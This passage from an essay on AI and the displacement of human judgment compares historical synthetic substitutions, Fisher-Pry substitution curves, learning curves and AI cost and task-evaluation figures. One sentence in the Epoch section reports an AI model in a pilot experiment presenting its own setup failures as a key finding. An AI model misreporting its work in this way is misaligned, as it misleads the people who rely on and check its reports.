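Suppose an analyst could move to either of two occupations with a million jobs each, one with a similarity of 0.9 and the other 0.3. If neither is expected to grow, transferability is 0.6. If AI then halves the number of jobs in both, the formula's numerator and denominator also halve, so transferability is still 0.6. The formula can reflect a shock to one occupation, but not one that shrinks all of them by the same proportion. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge more broadly that the relationships behind their index may not hold if AI makes entire skills redundant across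 many occupations. They warn that even child care, which has little exposure to AI, could become more precarious if many displaced clerks moved into it.

Kishtainy doubts that AI will leave people with no jobs to move into. The economist William Nordhaus devised tests for whether an economy is approaching runaway growth and human obsolescence, and most of the conditions are far from being met. Much of the economy is physical, and AI would have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. That is a good reason to expect jobs to remain, but it is less reassuring for people who sell judgment, because an accountant who becomes a hairdresser can no longer earn money from knowing accountancy.

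### Judgment as a bundle

An employer who hires a doctor or a manager gets one person who makes predictions, decides which outcomes matter, and answers for the result if it goes wrong. No single component of this judgment corresponds to indigotin, the one molecule that makes indigo blue.

Forecasts of automation change a lot when researchers break jobs into tasks. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* recounts how Frey and Osborne had experts score 702 US occupations as wholes and concluded that 47% were at high risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn looked at tasks instead and put the share of jobs at high risk at 9–14% across rich countries. The estimates can differ even if both groups agree about what machines can do. In a town with 100 bookkeepers, for example, experts who picture the job as entering and reconciling figures will count all 100 as replaceable. If 85 of them also chase late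 payments and advise the owner, a study of tasks may count only 15. The two published estimates predate current AI, so the contrast between them is more useful than either figure.

However, natural materials also combined several qualities, and most indigo buyers decided they wanted only the blue. Employers can separate the parts of judgment in a similar way. A hospital might have software read tissue slides and keep a pathologist to sign the reports. If one pathologist can sign for ten times as many patients, a person is still responsible for each report, but nine in ten pathologists lose that work.

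This only saves money if the pathologist can sign without repeating the work. If signing honestly means examining every slide again, the hospital gets a second opinion but saves no labour. The objection is therefore strongest where a person can't take responsibility for a decision without thinking it through, as when a parole board decides whether to release a prisoner.

### AI's dependence on recorded human judgment

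BASF made indigo without indigo plants, but AI models learn from what people have written and decided. People might therefore have a lasting role in supplying training data to the models that compete with them.

Margarine is a closer precedent here than indigo. Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch who wrote a doctoral dissertation on artificial butter, compares its raw materials with training data. People with few alternatives grew the oil palms, peanuts and coconuts that factories turned into margarine. Today, people in the same countries write text and label pictures for AI companies. A synthetic product can thus create poorly paid work far from the workers it displaces. But making more margarine always required harvesting more oil crops, whereas a model can answer another million questions without anyone labelling another picture.

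Some of the labelling work is already disappearing. According to Outlook Business' *The Inference*, India became a hub for it because of its large, computer-literate workforce. Companies now automate the simpler tasks or use synthetic data, meaning computer-generated examples.

Models can also learn without human answers when a computer can check the result. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model trained on mathematics and programming problems. A program checked each final answer or ran the code, and training reinforced the attempts that succeeded. This training included no worked solutions, yet the model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. Later that year, in *Absolute Zero*, Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model write its own programming problems as well, and a computer again checked the answers.

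Both systems started from a model trained on a vast amount of human text, so neither did entirely without people. A computer also can't test whether a sentencing decision was just. Where no automatic check exists, developers still need people to judge which answers are better, or another model trained to imitate their judgments. Developers will therefore probably depend on people longest for setting values.

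Even if AI always depends on human judgment, very few people might be employed to provide it. Suppose an insurer's staff used to decide a million claims a year, at half an hour each. That is 500,000 hours of work, or about 280 full-time jobs. A model now decides the claims, but people must still decide one in every 500 afresh to keep it in line with what the insurer wants. This takes 1,000 hours a year, a little over half of one full-time job.

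### Which substitutions people remember

Writers who argue from history usually pick substitutions that readers have heard of, and dramatic replacements are easier to remember than failures. Suppose that, of 100 synthetic products, 20 displaced the natural product, 30 shared the market with it and 50 failed. If histories cover 18 of the displacements, six of the shared markets and one failure, a reader will find that 18 of 25 cases, or 72%, ended in displacement, when the true figure is 20%.

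Libby's essay has this weakness. It was published by RethinkX, a research group that forecasts technological disruption, and claims that a disruption usually takes "one or two decades" once it starts. Madder and indigo fit this claim, and so does synthetic rubber in wartime America. The rubber's main ingredient came largely from corn alcohol in 1943 and mainly from petroleum by the end of 1944. Making the ingredient from alcohol cost about five times as much as making it from petroleum, and the product was the same.

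Rubber does not fit the pattern of synthetic products replacing natural ones. Libby reports that natural rubber fell from 99.6% of the US market in 1940 to less than 15% of a larger supply about five years later, but that world production of natural rubber overtook synthetic again after the war and stayed ahead until 1960. Libby also quotes the chemist Marcellin Berthelot, who predicted in 1894 that factories would replace indigo fields and that people in 2000 would eat artificial meat. Berthelot was right about indigo, but Libby treats artificial meat as a disruption that is only now taking off. If an overdue replacement can be counted as one in its early stages, no delay can be evidence against the pattern.

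Historians at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science argue in *From Natural to Synthetic?* that even the standard accounts of successful "replacement" leave out decades of marketing, politics and continued use of the natural product. When BASF launched its synthetic indigo, other German producers suspected that it was only refined plant dye. The company avoided the word "artificial" and sold it as "pure indigo". A wartime blockade cut the German manufacturer of synthetic camphor off from its raw material. These details matter for predicting how fast a substitute will spread, but they don't change the outcome for the indigo planters.

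The historians' strongest example is manure. In the 1930s citrus groves were expanding quickly in British-ruled Palestine, and synthetic fertiliser was plentiful and cheaper than before the First World War. Demand for manure still grew, even as manure became scarce and alarmingly expensive. Jewish citrus experts argued that only organic matter could keep the soil in good physical condition, and that Palestinian farmers could spare the manure they used on staple crops and use synthetic fertiliser instead.

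In *British Mandate Palestine*, Novick (2026) describes the manure trade that followed. Settlers sought manure from peasants and Bedouin, and some of it was stolen. The fields it came from lost fertility. The government restricted the burning and export of manure and supported imports from neighbouring countries. In 1945 a government farm at Acre reported a trial in which each of three organic manures raised yields markedly on its own but had little or no effect where the soil also received chemical fertiliser.

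The trial suggests that growers may have been paying a high price for something that added little to their harvest, although the trial did not measure the long-term condition of the soil. Buyers of human judgment could likewise keep paying a high price for years after tests show that a machine does as well without it. Other people may also be harmed, as the farmers whose fields lost their manure were. If wealthy clients bid up the price of experienced doctors, poorer patients may have to settle for software, whether or not it suits them.

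Attachment to the natural product can also change over time. German life reformers, who wanted people to live more naturally, welcomed artificial fertiliser in the 1870s and 1880s as a step towards freedom. By the early twentieth century a new generation rejected it as unnatural, out of concern about racial degeneration and global trade, according to *Artificial or Biological?*. The fertiliser's chemistry can't explain this reversal, which would also have been hard to forecast from prices.

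### What the comparison can still do

If three of five famous substitutions ended in full displacement, it doesn't follow that accountants face a 60% chance of replacement. The sample is tiny, and the cases were chosen because they are famous. They also aren't independent, since BASF helped destroy the markets for both madder and plant indigo with dyes made from coal tar.

The cases are more useful for identifying conditions to check. The rubber case is a reason to ask whether any clients need something that accounting software can't provide, and a firm can find out by offering them a cheaper service without the accountant. The manure trial is a reason to test whether the accountant's review still catches errors once the software has done its work. Accountants whose pay is rising because AI has made bookkeeping cheap should take the weavers' history as a warning and find out how well AI already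 does the audit.

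## Whether a substitution that has begun runs to completion

When AI's share of the work in a profession rises from 5% to 10%, people in that profession want to know where it will stop. *A simple substitution model of technological change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971) gave forecasters a formula for such questions. It assumes that a substitute with a few percent of a market will go on to win all of it, at a speed that can be estimated from its early growth. Fisher and Pry found that the formula fitted a wide variety of past substitutions "remarkably well". In several of their cases, a synthetic product was still replacing a natural one at the time, so we can now check the forecasts.

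### The Fisher-Pry model

Dattee, FitzPatrick and Weil, in *The dynamics of technological substitutions*, list the model's assumptions. Many technical advances are new ways of meeting an old need, new technologies often supplant old ones completely, and the substitute's percentage growth rate is proportional to the share that the old product still holds. If F is the substitute's share and a is a constant, then

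growth of F per year = 2a × F × (1 − F)

While F is small, almost the whole market is left to win and the share grows exponentially. It gains the most percentage points a year at 50%, then slows as fewer buyers of the old product remain. Solving the equation gives

F/(1 − F) = exp(2a(t − t0))

where t is the year and t0 is the year in which the share reaches 50%. The left side is the ratio of new product to old, and it grows by the same factor every year. On a logarithmic scale it makes a straight line, so two observations are enough to draw the whole curve.

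The takeover time is how long the substitute needs to go from 10% of the market to 90%. Over that period the ratio rises from 1/9 to 9, or 81-fold. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4, so

takeover time = 4.4/2a = 2.2/a

Suppose a substitute has 10% of a market in year 0 and 25% in year 10. The ratio of its share to the rest of the market has tripled in ten years, from 1/9 to 1/3. If it keeps tripling at that rate, it reaches 1 in year 20 (a 50% share), 3 in year 30 (75%) and 9 in year 40 (90%). The takeover time, from 10% to 90%, is therefore 40 years, and a is about 0.055.

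The ratio of two products' sales also grows by a constant factor when each product's sales grow at a steady rate. UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, reported that use of synthetic rubber had grown 8% a year for more than 20 years, while use of natural rubber grew 3–4%. If natural rubber grows 3.5% a year, the ratio of synthetic to natural rises by about 4.3% a year, which implies a takeover time of about a century. Growers would sell more natural rubber every year for most of that century, and the forecast that synthetic rubber will eventually replace it depends entirely on the difference in growth rates continuing.

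Fisher and Pry had a reason for expecting substitutions to run to completion once they had begun. In a passage that *Killer Technologies* (2019) quotes, they explained that the speed of a substitution measures how unequal the two competitors are, not how fast technology is advancing. If the inequality stays the same, so does the speed. But the inequality could change if the old product improves, the new one disappoints, or the last buyers to switch want something different from the first.

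### How the forecasts turned out

Fisher and Pry fitted their curve to 17 substitutions, mostly in the United States. The table lists those in which a synthetic product competed with a natural one, except for a second soap case, in Japan.

| Substitution | Takeover time | Fitted year of 50% | Fitted year of 90% | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detergent for soap | 9 years | 1951 | 1955 | Nearly complete in laundry, but bath soap survived |
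| Synthetic for natural tyre cords | 18 years | 1948 | 1957 | Complete |
| Margarine for butter | 56 years | 1957 | 1985 | Peaked at about 73% in the 1970s and fell to 42% by 2010 |
| Plastic for leather | 57 years | 1957 | 1985 | Incomplete, with leather keeping several large uses |
| Synthetic for natural rubber | 58 years | 1956 | 1985 | Stalled at about two-thirds in the US and 52% worldwide |
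| Synthetic for natural fibres | 58 years | 1969 | 1998 | About 73% worldwide in 2023, counting rayon |

The detergent and tyre-cord curves passed 90% well before 1971, so they describe what had already happened. The other four curves were forecasts, and all of them turned out to be wrong.

A lack of data doesn't explain the missed forecasts either. *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013) notes that fitting a curve of this kind requires observations from beyond its inflexion point, which is the 50% mark in this model. On the fitted curves, synthetic fibres had just passed that mark in 1971, and margarine, plastic and synthetic rubber each had about three-quarters of their markets. Apparently, a substitute can fail to take over a market completely even after it has taken most of it.

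Tyre makers still use mostly natural rubber in heavy-duty truck and aircraft tyres, though synthetics had seemed to threaten even these uses. Meegama reported in *The Influence of Price Factors in the Competition* that research had taken synthetics into this "last bastion" of natural rubber, and so widened the competition between the two.

The model did better with industrial processes. Fisher and Pry expected the basic oxygen furnace to replace the open-hearth furnace in American steelmaking within a few years, and it eventually did so completely. Buyers of steel mostly don't care which furnace it came from, just as buyers of blue cloth didn't care where the indigotin came from. But their 17 cases also included plastic replacing metal in cars. The fitted curve put plastic's share at about 6% in 1971 and 50% by 1981, yet cars are still mostly metal. Of all the cases, this one is most like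 forecasting AI's future share from its first few percent.

### Why butter came back

In the mid-twentieth century, it was unclear how butter would survive competition from margarine. *Future of Butter*, a 1950 New Zealand newspaper article, reported that a Professor Riddet believed margarine was as nutritious as butter and saw no obvious reason for consumers to pay more for butter. But he thought butter had advantages as a "natural" food with social standing, at least among people who had jobs and could afford it.

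Rothney (1955), in *The Utilization of Fats and Oils in the Lansing Area*, studied butter and margarine use in one Michigan city by interviewing several hundred households in 1949 and again in 1954. Margarine was replacing butter at the table, mainly in families with low incomes or young homemakers. People said they used margarine because it was cheaper and tasted similar, and many still preferred the flavour of butter. The age pattern could be read as a reason for the switch to continue along a Fisher-Pry curve, since young households would grow older and the butter eaters would die, but market share doesn't show whether people like the substitute or are putting up with it.

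By the mid-1970s the average American ate about 12 pounds of margarine a year and a little over 4 pounds of butter. Doctors' warnings about saturated fat and the end of the federal margarine tax in 1950 had both helped margarine. In 1990 a Dutch experiment found that trans fats, which form when manufacturers partly hydrogenate vegetable oil to harden it, were at least as bad for cholesterol as saturated fat. Scrinis (2014), in *Margarine, butter, and the trans-fats fiasco*, points out that people had argued over the two spreads for a century and overlooked the problem. Butter overtook margarine again in about 2005. In 2010 the average American ate 4.9 pounds of butter and 3.5 pounds of margarine, whereas the fitted curve put margarine's share of the market at 98%.

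Price probably explains less of this than one might think. Mendez, Peacock and Stevenson's *Inconsistent evidence for price substitution between butter and margarine* collected 51 estimates from 18 studies of how the price of one spread affects sales of the other, and the estimates did not agree.

An employer might likewise discover a flaw in AI's decisions many years after adopting it. Butter could return because dairies had never stopped making it and farmers still kept cows for milk and cheese. A profession that had trained no beginners for 30 years would be much harder to revive.

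### Cotton, wool and silk

The world produced about 124 million tonnes of fibre in 2023. Synthetics made from oil and gas accounted for 67% of it, with polyester alone accounting for about 57%. Viscose and similar fibres from wood pulp added 6%. Cotton made up about 20%, wool about 1% and silk less than 0.1%. Jute, flax and other plant fibres made up most of the rest.

Cotton has lost most of the roughly two-thirds market share it held in 1960, yet farmers now grow more than twice as much of it. Cotton absorbs sweat better and feels softer than polyester, but polyester dries faster, creases less and costs less, so many shirts and sheets combine the two. Robinson warns in *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change* that simple models of competition mislead partly because technologies also complement one another. When a mill replaces an all-cotton sheet with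 one that is half polyester, Fisher and Pry's method records a loss for cotton, but growers sell more cotton if the cheaper sheet sells more than twice as well.

Natural fibres lost some uses entirely. Tyre makers replaced cotton cords with rayon, then with nylon, polyester and steel. Nylon stockings went on sale across the United States in 1940, and silk stockings never regained their market. Silk growers now produce more than they did in 1960, but they sell it for scarves, dresses and ties. World wool production has fallen by roughly a third since 1960, and much of the wool still produced goes into suits, knitwear and carpets.

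These histories look much more like many separate substitutions, some complete and others hardly begun, than like one curve that stopped partway. Added together, they show the synthetic product's share rising smoothly as long as there are new uses for it to take over. The rise slows when the natural product is better for the uses that remain.

### Leather and Corfam

Cheap vinyl had already taken much of the shoe market from leather when the American chemical company DuPont presented Corfam to the shoe trade in 1963. Corfam was a porous plastic sheet that let some moisture escape, and DuPont soon began selling it to replace leather in the uppers of good shoes. It shed water, kept its shine and hardly needed polish. According to the Fisher-Pry curve, plastics then had more than 60% of the shoe market and would have 90% within about 20 years.

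Leather stretches where a foot presses on it, so an uncomfortable new shoe gets better with wear, but shoes made of Corfam, DuPont's synthetic leather, kept their original shape. They were also hot, and they cost too much to compete with vinyl, which was improving. DuPont gave up on Corfam in 1971 after losing about $100 million and sold the process to Poland. The name is now known mainly to people who wear glossy uniform shoes.

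DuPont matched the qualities it could measure in a laboratory but missed one that buyers noticed only after weeks of walking. A company testing AI against its own experts can make the same mistake if it tests one decision at a time. Clients may value an adviser who comes to know them over several years, and no test of single answers would detect that.

Leather was also protected because hides are a by-product of raising cattle for meat. The supply doesn't depend on demand for leather, so the price of hides can fall almost to nothing. Around 2019, American meatpackers were throwing away millions of hides a year. Some human judgment is also a by-product. A hospital pays a nurse to wash and lift a patient, and the nurse notices that the patient looks worse than yesterday. A machine that only noticed such changes would have to compete with something the hospital already gets free, but this protection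 would disappear if the machine could also wash and lift patients.

### How mined soda ash displaced the synthetic product

Soda ash, or sodium carbonate, is a raw material for glass and detergents. People once got it by burning seaweed and salt-loving plants, but chemical factories replaced that trade in the nineteenth century. From the 1880s American factories made soda ash from salt, limestone and ammonia by the Solvay process, and the substitution of synthetic for natural soda ash looked complete.

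In 1938 an oil company drilling in Wyoming found an enormous bed of trona, a mineral that yields soda ash after simple heating and purification. Mining began about ten years later. By the mid-1970s mines supplied more than half of American soda ash, and the country's last Solvay plant, which made soda ash synthetically, closed near Syracuse, New York, in 1986. Natural soda ash had gone from almost none of American production to all of it. Solvay plants used a lot of fuel, which became expensive in the 1970s, and they produced large amounts of salty waste as pollution rules became stricter. Countries without such deposits kept their synthetic plants, and most of the world's soda ash is still synthetic.

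The Fisher-Pry model can describe this episode, since it only requires that something new replace something old. But a forecaster in 1930 could not have drawn the curve, because the competitor did not exist yet. A vast new supply of cheap accountants is unlikely to turn up the way the Wyoming deposit did. If people ever win back work from AI on this scale, it will more probably be because AI, like the Solvay plants, turned out to have costs that employers hadn't counted.

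### Marchetti's energy forecasts

The most ambitious use of the model was at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna. In *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978) treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for one market, and examined about 300 cases, from single electricity systems to the whole world.

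When several products compete, their shares can't all follow Fisher-Pry curves and still add up to 100%. The group therefore gave every fuel its own curve except the oldest one still growing, which got the remaining share. That fuel's share rises, peaks and then declines as younger fuels expand. In most of the cases, no fuel got beyond 60–70%, because the next one arrived too soon. In this version of the model, the group had already dropped the assumption that each new product takes the whole market, but they still assumed that a fuel in decline keeps declining.

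In early tests, the group used only figures from 1900 to 1920 to reproduce the next 50 years of world energy shares, with an error of about 7% by the end of that period, despite a depression and a world war. A new fuel took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of world energy.

Marchetti and colleagues projected that nuclear power would supply 6% of the world's primary energy in 2000, up from about 2%, and it did supply about 6%. However, they had based this number on power stations that were under construction or planned, so its accuracy is weak evidence for the curve. For the years after 2000, they assumed that nuclear power would grow at the same rate as coal, oil and gas had before it, which would have raised its share from 6% to about 15% in 2023. The actual share in 2023 was 4–5%, lower than in 2000. Coal also broke the rule about declining fuels. Its share of world energy rose from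 about 25% in 2000 to about 30% in 2011, mostly because of China.

The group acknowledged a weakness in its method. Fleck, one of its members, explained the curves as the sum of countless small decisions, like the spread of flu, but could measure the crucial parameters only after a substitution was under way. Peterka, another member, derived the curves from differences in profit between competing industries. Spinrad (1979), in *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution*, objected that Peterka's derivation followed from how centrally planned economies invest, and proposed a different one for market economies. If profits drive substitution, as Peterka thought, a forecast's accuracy depends on the difference in profits lasting. That difference didn't last for nuclear power, because reactors became more expensive to build and accidents turned many voters against them.

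### What early growth can tell us about AI

Many later models let the new product level off below 100%. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) reviews several that include a saturation level, the size at which growth stops. With a ceiling L on the substitute's share, the formula becomes

F/(L − F) = exp(k(t − tm))

where k sets the speed and tm is the year in which the share reaches half of L. Suppose AI makes 2% of a certain kind of decision in year 0 and 5% in year 5. Both of the following curves pass exactly through those points.

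| Year | Share with no ceiling | Share with a ceiling of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 12% | 11% |
| 15 | 26% | 21% |
| 20 | 47% | 30% |
| 30 | 86% | 38% |

After ten years the curves are less than one percentage point apart, a difference too small for any ordinary survey of employers to detect. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) points out that growth in the Fisher-Pry model is exponential at first. Growth toward a ceiling is also exponential at first, and the ceiling doesn't slow it noticeably until the share is a fair fraction of that ceiling.

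Fast growth doesn't show whether a substitution will run to completion. The share of research at Anthropic led by Claude rose from about 1% in February 2026 to about 26% in August. A Fisher-Pry curve fitted to those two figures reaches 92% by the following February, but a curve with a 40% ceiling fits them too and reaches just under 40% by then.

A few more years of data would help somewhat to show whether there is a ceiling. The ratio of AI decisions to human ones in the table grows 2.6-fold every five years if there is no ceiling, but with the 40% ceiling its five-year growth slows from 2.6-fold to 2.4-fold, 2.1-fold and then 1.6-fold. Such a slowdown would be a sign of a ceiling, though a recession or a shortage of computer chips could have the same effect for a while. The absence of a slowdown would be only weak evidence that displacement will be complete, because synthetic rubber also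 grew steadily before it stalled.

Asking why people switched is more informative than counting how many did. Rothney's question to the homemakers of Lansing would work for AI too. A firm that uses AI for contract review because the results are better will probably keep using it, but one that uses it because lawyers are expensive, and thinks the results are worse, might go back if it had more money or suffered one bad mistake. It would also be useful to know the rate at which customers return to human advisers, which a count of users does not show.

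Forecasters can also look at how much each side can still improve. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2011) explains why some new technologies win immediately and others take decades. It weighs the obstacles facing the new technology against the remaining opportunities to improve the old one. Dattee and colleagues simulate the "sailing ship effect", in which a threatened technology improves in response to its rival and delays the takeover. It is harder for an AI system to overtake radiologists who become more accurate each year with better scanners than radiologists whose accuracy has been flat for 20 years.

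The best evidence comes from splitting the market by use, as with the fibres. Suppose AI decides 30% of an insurer's claims. It might decide nearly all the claims for broken windscreens and stolen phones and almost none of those for serious injury. The substitution would then be finished in one part of the business, and the insurer could infer very little about injury claims from its growth so far. If AI instead decided 30% of every kind of claim, including injuries, and that share was rising in each, there would be much stronger evidence that the substitution will run to completion.

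## How far costs must fall before the natural product disappears

Splitting a market by use shows where a substitute has already replaced the natural product, but not how much cheaper it must become to replace it everywhere else. Natural producers can often respond to a cheaper substitute by cutting their own prices, so the substitute has to sell for less than the lowest price any of them can accept. Whether it can do so depends on how fast its costs fall as its makers gain experience.

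### Learning curves

In the standard learning curve, unit cost falls by the same fraction with each doubling of cumulative output, which is everything the industry has made since it began.

cost = starting cost × (cumulative output / starting output)^(−b)

The exponent b determines how fast the cost falls. With b at 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. Suppose a factory has made 1,000 tonnes of a synthetic that now costs $10 a kilogram to make.

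| Cumulative output (tonnes) | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10.00 |
| 2,000 | $8.00 |
| 4,000 | $6.40 |
| 8,000 | $5.12 |
| 16,000 | $4.10 |
| 32,000 | $3.28 |
| 64,000 | $2.62 |

The factory saves its first $2 a kilogram by making another 1,000 tonnes, but to save the last 66 cents in the table it has to make another 32,000. Growers of the natural product learn too, but they started long ago. If they have grown 10 million tonnes so far and now grow 200,000 a year, they will need 50 years to double that total. Robinson put this difference into a model of competing technologies. In the model, the difference helped the newcomer a lot at first, but less as the newcomer's own learning curve flattened.

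If the natural product sells for $5, the factory breaks even after about 8,600 tonnes, having lost about $11 million on the way. Someone has to cover that loss, but the factory can keep it small by selling first to buyers who already pay a lot. Robinson pointed out that plastics replaced whalebone and tortoiseshell before they replaced glass and metal.

The cost at which a synthetic product stops getting cheaper also matters. Robinson guessed that fruit-picking machines would end up costing about as much as picking by hand, which helped to explain why they had spread only where wages were high. Computers ended up orders of magnitude cheaper than human calculators. Spriggs reports that neoprene, an early synthetic rubber, fell from $1 a pound in 1931 to 65 cents in 1941, when natural rubber cost 23 cents.

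### What natural producers can do

Suppose $5 a kilogram covers all of the growers' costs, including land, planting and interest, while $3 covers only harvesting. Once the crop is in the ground, growers can't recover what they spent on planting, so selling at any price above $3 is better than letting the crop rot. If they cut their price to $3, the factory has to make about 42,000 tonnes before it breaks even, and its losses before then rise from $11 million to $48 million. Investors who foresee this may never build the factory.

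Growers can keep selling for a while at a price that covers only harvesting, but nobody replants at that price. A rubber tree takes six or seven years to reach tapping size and then yields for about 25 more, so a price that pays only for tapping could keep natural rubber on sale for decades before the supply ran out. Professional training is a similar investment. A lawyer of 55 might carry on at half the usual fee, but few students would start law school if they expected to earn that little. The profession could look healthy for years even though too few new lawyers were joining to replace those who would retire.

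Natural producers can also lower their real costs. Rubber breeders raised yields from around 500 kilograms a hectare to well over 1,000. Because tapping a tree takes about the same work whatever its yield, this roughly halved the labour needed per kilogram. In the example, if better plants cut the harvesting cost from $3 to $2, the factory's break-even point would rise to about 148,000 tonnes. Indigo planters tried both price cuts and research, but the German factories' costs fell faster than theirs.

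A by-product is the hardest natural product to undercut, because its supply barely depends on its price. Hides are by-products, and so is the glycerine that soapmakers get from fats. Chemical companies had made glycerine from petroleum since the 1940s. Then governments began to encourage biodiesel, and every 100 kilograms of biodiesel leaves about 10 kilograms of glycerine. Glycerine became almost worthless, but biodiesel producers did not slow down, because their business was selling fuel. Dow closed its synthetic glycerine plant in Texas in 2006. Other firms then started turning natural glycerine into epichlorohydrin, the chemical that synthetic plants had used to make glycerine.

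### Semi-synthetic artemisinin

Artemisinin is the key ingredient in the main treatments for malaria. Until 2013 drug makers got it only from sweet wormwood, an annual crop. After the price reached $1,100 a kilogram in 2005, farmers planted so much that there was a glut by 2007, according to PATH's *Partnership yields a new approach to a key malaria drug ingredient*. PATH, a global-health organisation, coordinated the search for a steadier source with $64 million from the Gates Foundation.

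Jay Keasling's group at the University of California, Berkeley, engineered a yeast that makes a close precursor of artemisinin, and the French drug company Sanofi converted the precursor into the finished chemical. People called the product semi-synthetic because the last steps were ordinary chemistry. Sanofi built the capacity to make almost 60 tonnes a year, about a third of what the world needed. PATH estimated that producing a finished drug took about three months from the laboratory, compared with about ten months from seed.

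Sanofi needed to sell its synthetic artemisinin for $350 to $400 a kilogram to break even. By 2016, plant artemisinin had been selling for less than $250 for two years. Scientific American's *Synthetic Biology's First Malaria Drug Meets Market Resistance* (2016) reported that Sanofi had made no artemisinin in 2015 and was selling the factory. If its break-even price was $375, the middle of that range, Sanofi would have lost about $7.5 million by selling a full year's output at the plant price.

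The farmers had outcompeted the yeast-made ingredient by planting more wormwood, which they could do within a season and without a new technique. Spriggs's ratchet depends on the factory staying open after the shortage ends, because producers don't learn to lower their costs while the fermenters are idle. Price was not the only obstacle. Rival drug makers were reluctant to buy an ingredient from Sanofi, and better diagnosis had stopped demand from growing.

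Spriggs thought that a stable price was one of synthetic rubber's main attractions, but drug makers wouldn't pay even a little extra for a steadier supply of artemisinin. The figures in the Scientific American article imply that a treatment uses roughly half a gram of artemisinin, so the semi-synthetic version would have added about 6 cents to a treatment that Sanofi sold for 92 cents. PATH's *Semi-synthetic artemisinin for malaria treatment* reports that drug makers still complain of the price gap. It likens the synthetic to fire insurance and warns that 97% of the supply for global health programmes comes from a single country. Each drug maker would bear the extra cost alone, while all of them would benefit if the synthetic prevented a shortage.

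The supply of human experts can't grow as quickly as wormwood farmers increased their crop. Training enough radiologists to relieve a shortage takes about a decade, so an AI service has much longer than Sanofi had to find customers and improve while radiologists are expensive.

### The falling price of AI

AI has become cheaper much faster than any synthetic material did. The research group Epoch AI tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that this cost falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI model needed about $0.30 a question to score 75% on a PhD-level science exam. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question. The decline is fastest for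 new abilities, at 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter after two years. One commenter, Nils Lehr, objected that AI companies' investors cover part of the cost, so prices may have fallen faster than costs.

Other estimates are much lower, mostly because they measure the price of something else. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the list prices of hundreds of models for capability. The price per token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall in the last six months. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) made a similar adjustment and found a fall of 71% a year, but the average price that buyers paid fell only 17%, because they took most of the gain as better models rather than cheaper tokens.

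| What the price buys | Source | What $1 becomes after a year |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed benchmark score, by the cheapest route | Roodman and Bye | 8 cents |
| A token, adjusted for capability | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 29 cents |
| A token, adjusted for capability | Zhu | 60 cents |
| A token of whatever buyers actually chose | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | 83 cents |

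Employers want finished work, though, and the newest models use many tokens to produce it. Zhu could not establish any quality-adjusted fall in the price of a completed task, but the test was weak because all its token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes a task on one set of benchmarks. People charged an average of $24.79 a task in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), where AI agents took 88% less time on the tasks that both completed. The two prices are for different tasks, so they don't show whether people or AI are cheaper, but they do show that the price of using AI isn't always trivial. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observed in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be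 worth using for many tasks.

A firm that is content with last year's quality can expect its AI bill to fall steeply, but the bill may not fall at all if the firm always wants the best judgment available.

### AI on whole tasks

In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals in 44 occupations for real pieces of their work, which had taken an average of seven hours each. Other experts then compared AI's attempts at the same tasks with the human originals. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of the tasks. Reviewing a piece of work took an expert 109 minutes on average and cost $86.

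At that hourly rate, doing a seven-hour task from scratch costs about $330. If an expert checks the AI's attempt and starts again whenever it isn't good enough, and half the attempts pass, then, ignoring the AI's own fee,

expected cost = $86 + 0.5 × $330 = $251

The firm saves about a quarter of the cost. If fewer than 26% of the attempts passed, it would spend less without the AI. Even if every attempt passed and the AI were free, the task would still cost $86 as long as an expert checked it.

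Epoch AI has since tried to automate its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. A person would still have had to reject or revise every output, so this did not save 65% of the work. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. To catch a mistake like that, a reviewer has to understand the experiment, not just read the conclusions.

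By November newer models were available, and Epoch tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees. By then Epoch had dropped basic chart-making from the test because an earlier model usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step. Savings of this kind arrive abruptly, when a model becomes reliable enough for people to stop redoing its work.

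### The full cost of one judgment

An employer deciding between a person and a machine should compare

full cost = price + review + chance of an error × cost of an error

Suppose an insurer has to decide a claim, and a wrong decision costs it $500. An AI system costs $2, an employee's time to review the result costs another $30, and 5% of decisions are still wrong. An experienced adjuster charges $100 and is wrong 2% of the time.

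| | AI with review | Adjuster |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $2 | $100 |
| Review | $30 | none |
| Expected cost of errors | $25 | $10 |
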